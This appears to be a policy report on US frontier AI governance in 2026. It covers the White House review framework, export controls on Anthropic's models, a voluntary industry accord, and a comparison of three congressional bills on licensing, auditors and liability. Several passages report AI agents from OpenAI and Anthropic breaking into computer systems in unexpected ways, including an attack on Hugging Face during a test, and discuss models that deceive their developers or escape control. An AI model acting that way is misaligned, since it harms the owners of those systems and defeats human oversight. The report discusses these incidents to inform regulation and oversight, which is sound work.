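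The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Only the participating companies can read it, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports, citing sources, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term.

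The framework also leaves out open models, even though a check before release matters most for them. A company can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

On 12 June, ten days after the order, a letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026). The models returned on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. Cody argues that the government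 could not easily sustain the ban while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, writing that at the government's request it was starting with a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The delay lasted only 12 days, but the framework for reviewing models did not exist yet, so OpenAI had no written rules to follow or invoke.

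### The accord and its deadlines

Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the accord. They promised internal controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards.

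Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as an invitation to the companies to "police yourselves".

The accord set no deadlines, but an administration task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed on some with the six companies on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done. The companies must have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027.

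The last commitment is weaker. The companies "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules on who may conduct them. But Bullock, who has no such stake, raised a similar worry about Illinois's audits.

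### What happens if a company refuses?

| Step | Legal basis | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Early access under the June order | The president's general authority over federal agencies | None under the order |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law, most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Fines, and possibly prison for wilful violations |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | None, since it was only a request | None directly |
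| The accord and its deadlines | None beyond the companies' own promises | None for leaving; a company that lied about complying might face a deception case |

The Federal Trade Commission would bring any deception case, and its chairman helps lead the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The commission could act only against false or misleading statements, so a company could avoid a case by openly dropping its promise.

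Export control law is much stronger. The 2018 act lets Commerce require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals inside the United States. Commerce can impose this requirement by writing to a single company, without first proposing a rule for public comment. Congress also exempted these decisions from most ordinary court review, although a company can still challenge a decision as unconstitutional.

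Anthropic might have had a good argument that answering a user's question is not an export, because the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department had generally not treated the use of software over the internet as an export. But a lawsuit could easily have lasted longer than the 19 days the models were unavailable, and settling was faster. Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

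The Center for American Progress sees a "stark contradiction" between these controls and section 3(c) of the June order, which provides that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. Legally, there may be no contradiction, because another clause preserves agencies' existing powers and Commerce already had power over exports. Section 3(c) therefore gave developers much less protection than they might have thought.

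The episode also makes it harder to take "voluntary" literally in the rest of the table. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after its main rival lost two models, so it could see what officials were able to do even if they made no threat.

### The case for acting through the president

The executive branch acted quickly. The framework was finished about two months after Trump's order, while the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is still not law. If a model on sale today can break into hospital computer systems, it is unwise to wait for the next Congress.

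Officials can also correct a mistake faster than Congress can. They shortened the planned review before Trump signed the order, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic in under three weeks. The 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws shows how a fixed rule can go out of date while legislators wait for a report on whether to change it.

The NSA knows of weaknesses in government and foreign systems that it can't discuss publicly, and it can test whether a model finds them. Publishing the test might help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't explain why the public can't know which kinds of model the framework covers, how long a review may last or how a company can challenge the result.

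Even critics accept part of this case. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily.

### The case against discretion

Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids both ordinary rulemaking and accountability in court. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft, answers comments and gives reasons that a judge can review. Under the order, a company can't be sure whether its next model is covered. The order also gives companies no enforceable rights, so a company could not sue officials for breaking the order if they kept its model for 45 days instead of 30.

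The lack of published criteria makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened.

The treatment of Anthropic gives critics more evidence. The Defense Department has been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and the Commerce Department sent it an order, while OpenAI received a request. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump.

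Timing could also explain why the two companies were treated differently. Anthropic's models were already in use when officials decided to act, whereas OpenAI's model had not been launched, so a request was enough to delay the launch. OpenAI also faced that delay despite the Brockmans' donation. The two cases don't show that the administration punished an opponent and favoured a donor's company, but without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the administration can show whether Anthropic was singled out.

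Presidential policy is also easy to reverse. Biden collected voluntary commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Trump revoked Biden's order six months later and revived a form of government review 17 months after that, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports. It is hard to build an auditor or a testing office if the government may lose interest before hiring enough specialists.

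Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. The delays in June and July were too short to do much of either by themselves. Unpredictability could do more damage, because a foreign bank or hospital may hesitate to depend on a model that Washington can switch off overnight.

Congress could fix several of these faults without giving up speed. It could let officials stop a model immediately and require them to justify the order to a judge within days, as ARI proposes. Judges already review classified evidence in private in some national security cases. A statute can also keep the test questions secret while making the procedure public.

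### Who now wants a statute?

Before June, a company that disliked regulation could reasonably hope that Trump would protect it. By the end of June, the administration's approach had some in the industry "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). An expert quoted in Hendrix (2026), *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, called for rules that would give everyone a "more stable equilibrium". Anthropic's leaked bill would have required Commerce to persuade a court before blocking a model, and it can be read as an attempt to get this kind of stability.

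Some companies have more reason than others to want a law. A company whose chief executive can call the president may do better under presidential discretion than under rules that treat everyone alike. A smaller developer that can't read the framework has more to gain from published rules, as long as complying doesn't cost too much.

A new statute would protect companies only if it also limited the government's existing powers. If Congress created a licensing agency but left export law alone, Commerce could still ban foreigners from using a model the agency had approved. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and court review to apply whichever power the government uses, and suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction. Trump would have little reason to sign such a law, and a future Democratic president might not want to either.

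Supporters of licensing can present a bill such as Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release, as a formal version of what happened to GPT-5.6 in 2026. Republicans who defended the government's handling of that model will find it harder to call all prior approval unacceptable, especially if they picture a Democrat using the same discretion after 2028. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI could lawfully have refused, which a licensing law would not allow.

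A licensing statute would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but that any law licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. When the government licenses speech, courts usually demand clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. Critics find much the same things missing from the current system. A president who tried to license the whole industry without Congress would also have to contend with the Supreme Court, which expects Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic and political importance.

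The accord gives opponents of a statute an argument for waiting. Its deadlines fall just before and just after the new Congress meets in January. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and its aims include preventing overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). If the 120 days began when Trump announced the task force on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February. Opponents can ask Democrats to let the auditors do some work first. But companies that already pay for auditors would lose less if Congress made audits compulsory.

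The White House has considered turning the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Trump could probably make audits a condition of some government contracts, but he would almost certainly need a new law to fine a company simply for refusing an audit.

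## How strict should the rules be? The frontier bills before Congress compared

A company can leave the White House accord without breaking any law. Congress could make outside testing compulsory. In early December 2026, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills that would do so: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. They differ on who does the testing and whether a company needs permission before it releases a model.

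### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte published on 4 June. Much of the 269-page draft had little to do with catastrophic risk. It would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a "substantial factor" and to estimate the share of job losses AI caused, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It also included a study of government pressure on AI companies over content, and a programme for testing models that their makers volunteered. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the sponsors included several older bipartisan bills, one of which would write CAISI into law.

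When the sponsors introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July, they kept only the frontier rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress on any subject. The sponsors had also rewritten many of the rules:

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must publish a safety plan | Developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
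| Who needs a licensed auditor | The same developers | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A model that deceives its developer | Not reportable | Reportable if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
| Ownership filings | None | Yearly |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation | No channel for reporting violations |

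The $500 million figure comes from a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax. The July bill also let Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment, as the Foundation for American Innovation noted in an article praising the bill.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the lack of a whistleblower channel. Any member of the public could confidentially report a safety incident, so an employee could presumably report a model's escape. But an employee whose company quietly ignored its own safety plan might have no incident to report.

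The July text, published by Trahan's office, has three tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must report incidents and publish a transparency report when the model is released. Large developers must also publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it. Only very large developers need a licensed independent verification organisation, which judges whether their safeguards are good enough.

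A developer reaches a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. An independent lab that had spent $5 billion on training but had almost no revenue would need no safety plan. If it kept its best model for its own use, it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report either, because that duty starts when a developer makes a model available to others.

The regulator could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The sponsors seem to have assumed that dangerous models would keep needing more computing power. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has since disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Officials who wanted to cover such models would have to ask Congress to change the law.

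The auditor's test also sets no fixed limit on catastrophic risk. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, so a model that speeds up medical research could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify one that writes advertisements.

Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsors, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). He thought the bill was imperfect but wanted something that could pass this Congress. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he pushed for a committee markup in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September the bill was still pending before the House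 Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

### The Senate talks and Trahan's revision

For a few weeks the Senate looked more likely to act. On 10 September Gold reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. This was the duty-of-care bill that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating.

Among other senators, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had his testing bill. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, senators expected none of these proposals to advance.

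By 9 October the Thune–Klobuchar text appeared to be "a long way" from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing in the weeks after the election. Democrats also looked increasingly likely to win both chambers, which gave them a reason to wait for better terms. The Senate text was not among the three serious bills under consideration in December.

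On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

### The three bills in December

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three bills that would require approval before every release of an advanced model. In Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, he had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only a law could make every company accept them. Like Trahan's bill, his would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

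The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test each model before the company released it and before its own staff started using it. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve.

The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, which gives no size thresholds for MONITOR or SAFE AI and no start date for MONITOR. Details marked "July" come from the earlier FRONTIER text and may change.

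| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | July: those with models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Developers of advanced models | Developers of frontier models |
| Regulator | New Commerce Department office | New Commerce Department office | Commerce Department, including CAISI |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
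| Binding safety standards | None | In effect, whatever approval requires | Yes, set by the government |
| Power to block release | Yes | Yes, and no release without approval | Yes, including emergency orders |
| Liability | July: auditors largely immune | No new regime described | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Limits on pace | None | None | On growth in capabilities or on inputs |
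| Start | July: safety plans after a year, licensed auditors later | Not given | Emergency orders almost at once; most of the rest after 18 months |
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |

FRONTIER would still produce some federal rules. Under the July text, the Under Secretary would decide what a safety plan must cover and when an auditor's findings require corrective action. But no federal rule would specify how safe a model has to be.

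### One dangerous test result under three laws

Suppose a very large developer finishes a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. Tests before release show it could help a criminal with modest skills shut down the computers of a dozen hospitals at once. Nobody has been hurt, and the model hasn't escaped or deceived anyone. Assume each law is fully in force.

**FRONTIER.** The company would learn of an alarming test result first, and the government might not hear of it for some time, because the July bill's 72-hour deadline doesn't cover such results. The deadline applies only to stolen model weights, loss of control, some kinds of deception, and harm that has already happened.

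The licensed auditor could see the result, because the company must open its records. The auditor would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, but the report might be due only every six months. Officials would learn of the result on the day of release at the latest, when the company must publish its risk assessments. The company could redact sensitive parts of the public version but would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

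If the company's own safety plan forbade the release, going ahead would break the law. The company could be fined up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. If the plan allowed the release, only a Commerce order could stop it. Officials could probably issue one quickly once they knew enough, but they might not know enough in time. They would also have to decide how to weigh the model's benefits, since a program that finds security flaws in hospital systems can help hospitals fix them.

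Under MONITOR, the verification organisation would test the model, and the regulator would need the results to decide whether to approve its release. The model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, so nobody would have to act quickly to stop the release. A slow decision would cost the company money, whereas under FRONTIER it would leave the public exposed. The company might still be able to use the model internally, since the approval requirement applies to release.

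Under **SAFE AI**, government evaluators working at the company could run the test themselves, so Commerce might learn the result the same day. If the model fell below the federal standard, the company could not lawfully release it, and the commerce secretary could block the release. The evaluators' work would also cover internal use, which matters for a model that is good at hacking because OpenAI's agents caused damage during a test, before any release.

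Suppose the model reaches the public anyway and an attack costs the hospitals $300 million. Under FRONTIER, the hospitals would probably have to sue under ordinary state law and prove that the developer was careless. The test result would be strong evidence. The July bill exempts the auditor's report from public records requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). A court might still order the company to hand over its own documents. The hospitals would have little hope of suing the auditor. According to PolicyRisk, the auditor would have broad immunity, and the exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct wouldn't cover financial losses.

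MONITOR would probably leave the hospitals with the same lawsuit but make it harder to win, because the developer could point to the government's approval as evidence that it had been careful. American courts usually treat compliance with a regulation as relevant but not decisive.

SAFE AI would help the hospitals most if the model had attacked them on its own while working on an unrelated task, because that is clearly an unintended action against a third party. If the model had attacked on a criminal's instructions, the criminal would have intended the result but the developer would not. Whether the developer had to pay would depend on whose intentions count under the final bill.

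### Can private auditors be independent?

FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on private verifiers, and critics of private audits worry about who pays the auditors. Auditors would have few potential clients. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. An auditor with two of them as clients would lose about half its income if one left. The institute suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent at this scale.

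Supporters respond that verifiers can adapt faster than an agency. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI governance group, argued in a release published by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules" and then freezing them won't work. He wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

Under the July bill, an auditor must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. It loses its licence if models it has verified turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This exception gives auditors a good reason to document the problems they find.

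But the licence is nearly the only means of holding auditors to account, because the bill shields them from most lawsuits. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found a similar shield in the June draft. Without a shield, few firms might agree to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But if the regulator is reluctant to revoke licences, a careless auditor would have little to fear. The regulator would be especially reluctant if only two or three firms held licences, since revoking one could leave a developer without an auditor.

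### Does the government have the staff?

Licensing avoids this reluctance only if the agency can refuse a license and decide quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly thinks the requirement in OpenAI's blueprint would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows.

Suppose five labs each submit four models a year and a review occupies one team for six weeks. Two teams could finish about 17 reviews a year, so three of the 20 models would still be waiting at the end of the year. The backlog would grow every year until the agency hired a third team or reviewed models less carefully. Schiff's use of private verifiers would reduce the agency's workload, but the agency would then have to rely on the verifiers being independent.

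SAFE AI needs even more government staff. If each evaluator cost $250,000 a year, CAISI's whole appropriation of up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 would pay for 40 people, or eight at each of five labs, and leave nothing for computers, managers or writing the standards. The labs can also pay far more than the government, so they might hire away the best evaluators. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the lab may also be reluctant to offend it.

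These arguments support a bigger budget more than they support leaving the testing to others. US bank regulators already station examiners at the largest banks. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who backed FRONTIER, said he had worked to secure more money for CAISI in the fiscal 2027 appropriations process (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Congress could also charge the companies, as the July FRONTIER bill does, though that bill's fees cover only the cost of a register of large developers.

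Evaluators inside a company would give officials a lot of power over it. A hostile administration could use them to slow down one lab and leave its rival alone. Published standards would make this easier to detect. The SAFE AI Act at least requires standards, whereas the government had none in its dealings with Anthropic in June.

### What liability would add

Testing catches only the dangers that someone thought to test for. A developer that expects to pay for any harm its model causes has a reason to look for the others. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, would give a developer's other duties consequences. It also calls liability the hardest part to define, because courts need more guidance than a one-sentence principle provides.

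The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have chosen a fairly narrow target, harm to third parties. The rule would cover an agent that breaks into someone else's server, but probably not a bad answer to a medical question, which harms the user. Developers can object that an agent's behaviour also depends on the business that set it up and gave it passwords. But courts are used to dividing blame between several defendants, and the developer is often the only one that could have trained the model differently.

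Developers would also be liable if government evaluators mistakenly cleared a dangerous model. A hospital attacked by that model, for example, could still sue the developer. A company that escaped liability by passing a test would have less reason to report a danger that the test had missed, though developers might call it unfair to be held liable after meeting every federal standard.

### Limits on pace and the 18-month wait

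Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs they use to develop models. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of that work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capabilities needs an agreed way to measure them, and the labs disagree about how to do that. Inputs such as computing power are easier to count, but a company with a better training method could stay under a limit on inputs and still improve its AI quickly. The rule on human oversight may be the most practical of the three, because evaluators inside the lab could see whether people were reviewing the work.

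Other members of Congress would start with monitoring. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own, but it would not let officials slow developers down. Nobody outside the labs knows how much research is already automated, so this monitoring would help whoever later had to set a limit. It would be of little use, though, if automated research sped up before Congress could pass a second law.

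Hashim and colleagues think timing is also the weakest part of the SAFE AI Act. Most of it would take effect 18 months after enactment, which they call "a very, very long wait". If Trump signed it in July 2027, the main rules would begin in January 2029, the month he leaves office. The Commerce Department would write the standards under Trump and enforce them under his successor.

The delay gives the agency time to hire evaluators, and standards written in a hurry might be bad. FRONTIER is not obviously faster. The July text gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write licensing rules, and very large developers then have a year to hire an auditor, starting when the first suitable one is licensed. Even if that happened the day the rules came out, the process could take about 18 months, and the first report might come six months later.

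SAFE AI would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, which covers part of the gap. Congress could cover more of it by making companies share their existing test results from the first day, which would require very little preparation.

### Which bill could pass?

All three sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January. The new House can pass any of them with Democratic votes alone, but Senate Democrats will probably need at least four Republican votes to end debate.

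FRONTIER is probably the easiest of the bills to pass. Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce, the main committee for her bill, and three House Republicans sponsored the July version. They may sponsor the revised bill too if she keeps federal safety standards out of it. But their July announcement promised companies a single national standard, which the revised bill no longer offers. Trahan also has to persuade Democrats who think her bill is too weak now that two stronger ones exist.

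SAFE AI already has a Republican backer, Maloy, but it is still a discussion draft and would require much more. Its liability rules would probably also send it to the Judiciary committees, where another chair could hold it up. Its sponsors may have more success adding its provisions on evaluators or emergency powers to Trahan's bill.

MONITOR looks the least likely to become law as written. It has no Republican sponsor, and David Sacks and the investors have fought licensing harder than any other form of regulation. A Senate version of FRONTIER could still borrow from MONITOR, for example by requiring approval only for models that fail a first test.

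The power to stop a dangerous model has the broadest support. It appears in all three bills and in the text Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs House Energy and Commerce until January, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue", Hashim and Irwin reported. Congress might therefore pass a short bill with an emergency power and little else. In the hospital example, such a bill would let officials block the model but would not require anyone to tell them about the test.

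## How think tanks, fellows and expert witnesses influence lawmakers

Two of the three serious frontier AI bills rely on independent verification organisations, an idea that came from outside Congress. Few congressional offices have anyone who could design such a system. An aide who handles technology often handles several other subjects, and in 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science. Think tanks, nonprofits and companies now supply much of the technical expertise Congress lacks, along with draft bills and sometimes staff.

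### From a report to a bill

A think tank often starts with a report, and the timing can matter as much as the content, because an aide can't use a study that appears after the markup. In a well-timed essay on the June 2026 federal draft, Bullock proposed narrowing the preemption clause, and the July bill's version was close to his proposal. But state lawmakers, unions and House Democrats had also attacked the June clause, so nobody outside the sponsors' offices can say how much his essay influenced the change.

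Busy aides seldom read long reports, so a report's author asks to meet with an aide, explains the main point and leaves a one- or two-page summary. If the aide is interested, the author may later comment on drafts of a bill. Some groups instead take aides to meet experts. The Innovative Future Collective, which includes lobbyists for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, has been paying for congressional staff to visit San Francisco, Los Angeles and London, according to Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*.

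Other groups write bills themselves and look for a legislator to introduce them. In California, the legislature's analyses name the organisation behind a bill. Congress has no such practice, so the public learned about Anthropic's draft only because somebody leaked it.

The majority's staff choose most of the witnesses for a committee hearing, and the minority usually picks at least one. Witnesses submit written testimony, speak for about five minutes and answer questions. A hearing rarely settles the text of a bill, but it can give senators examples and phrases that they use for years.

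Experts also send written comments to federal agencies, which ask for them before issuing a rule or when they want advice. These comments can affect how an agency carries out a law Congress has passed.

People also take their ideas with them when they change jobs. Dean Ball returned to the Foundation for American Innovation after a few months in the White House in 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped write California's expert report and later joined Anthropic. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulatory capture doesn't require corruption and often happens through such job changes, the industry's greater expertise and control of the agenda. But a government that refused to hire anyone from a think tank or a lab would know much less about AI.

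### Fellows in congressional offices

Congress also lets outside organisations pay for temporary staff, called fellows. A fellow may write memos, prepare a senator's questions for a hearing and comment on bills, much as a regular aide would.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known AI fellowship programme, which places fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The foundation's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

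Critics told Politico that the fellows could lead Congress to focus on catastrophic risks rather than present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that the resulting rules would favour the leading AI companies. Horizon's director replied that the programme was not meant to promote any particular policy agenda.

In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also funding AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association, a scientific society, has run congressional fellowships since the 1970s.

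These reports show that donors paid for people with access to lawmakers, but not that a fellow changed a bill. Offices that ask for an AI fellow are probably interested in AI already, so researchers can't measure a fellow's effect simply by comparing those offices' bills with others'. If a programme received more requests for fellows than it could fill, researchers could learn more by comparing the offices that got one with those that narrowly missed out.

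### How verification organisations got into federal bills

In 2019 Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI safety. A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete for their business.

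The nonprofit Fathom later promoted a similar system in California and then in Washington. The evidence for each step is uneven:

| Step | Evidence | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Academic work to Fathom | Similar designs and Fathom's own accounts | Probable |
| Fathom to California's SB 813 | The legislature's analyses name Fathom as source and sponsor | Documented |
| Fathom and SB 813 to the June 2026 federal draft | The same name for the verifiers and a similar licensing system | Probable, but no public record shows who supplied the text |
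| June draft to the FRONTIER Act | Same lead sponsors and same term | Documented |
| FRONTIER Act to the MONITOR Act | Same term, a few months later | Inferred |

Fathom's accounts of where the idea came from differ. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom writer claimed to have developed the model with colleagues there "a decade ago", but Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says the organisation spent two years on it. Both could be true if the first refers to earlier academic work. Hadfield's book *Rules for a Flat World*, which argued for competing private regulators, came out about ten years ago. In *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, Andrew Freedman instead traces the idea to studying how the United States had governed earlier technologies.

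Fathom's link to legislation is much clearer in California. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in March 2025. McNerney's office cited a report recommending third-party assessments of AI, so Fathom was not the only influence on the bill.

Participation under the bill was voluntary at first. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) explains that developers who took part would have had civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. By May, the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

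If a certified medical program had given a patient a dangerous dose, the patient could not have won damages from the developer under the March version, but could have under the May version by proving that the developer had ignored warnings about the fault.

SB 813 stalled that year, and Fathom planned to try again with a different form of legal protection and to pursue similar bills in other states, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). A later version would have set up a state commission to write standards for auditors. The best-qualified auditors could have become independent verification organisations, which staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called "effectively super-auditors".

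The California Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists the governor's approval on 9 September. The bill establishes a state framework for deciding which organisations are qualified to assess AI systems, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

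By then the idea was already in Congress. The Great American AI Act, published that June, included "independent verification organization" among its key terms, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Fathom had used the term since at least October 2025.

However, IAPP traces the federal audit requirement to Illinois's SB 315. Both origins are plausible. Illinois made audits mandatory but doesn't license auditors, whereas licensing was central to Fathom's plan. Obernolte could also have learned of the California bill without Fathom's help, since he represents a California district and once served in the state Assembly.

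The federal sponsors also reversed parts of the California plan. They made verification compulsory for the largest developers, as Clark and Hadfield had wanted, and gave the legal protection to the verifiers instead of the developers. Fathom still welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. An advocate can therefore persuade lawmakers to include an institution in a bill without controlling how they change it.

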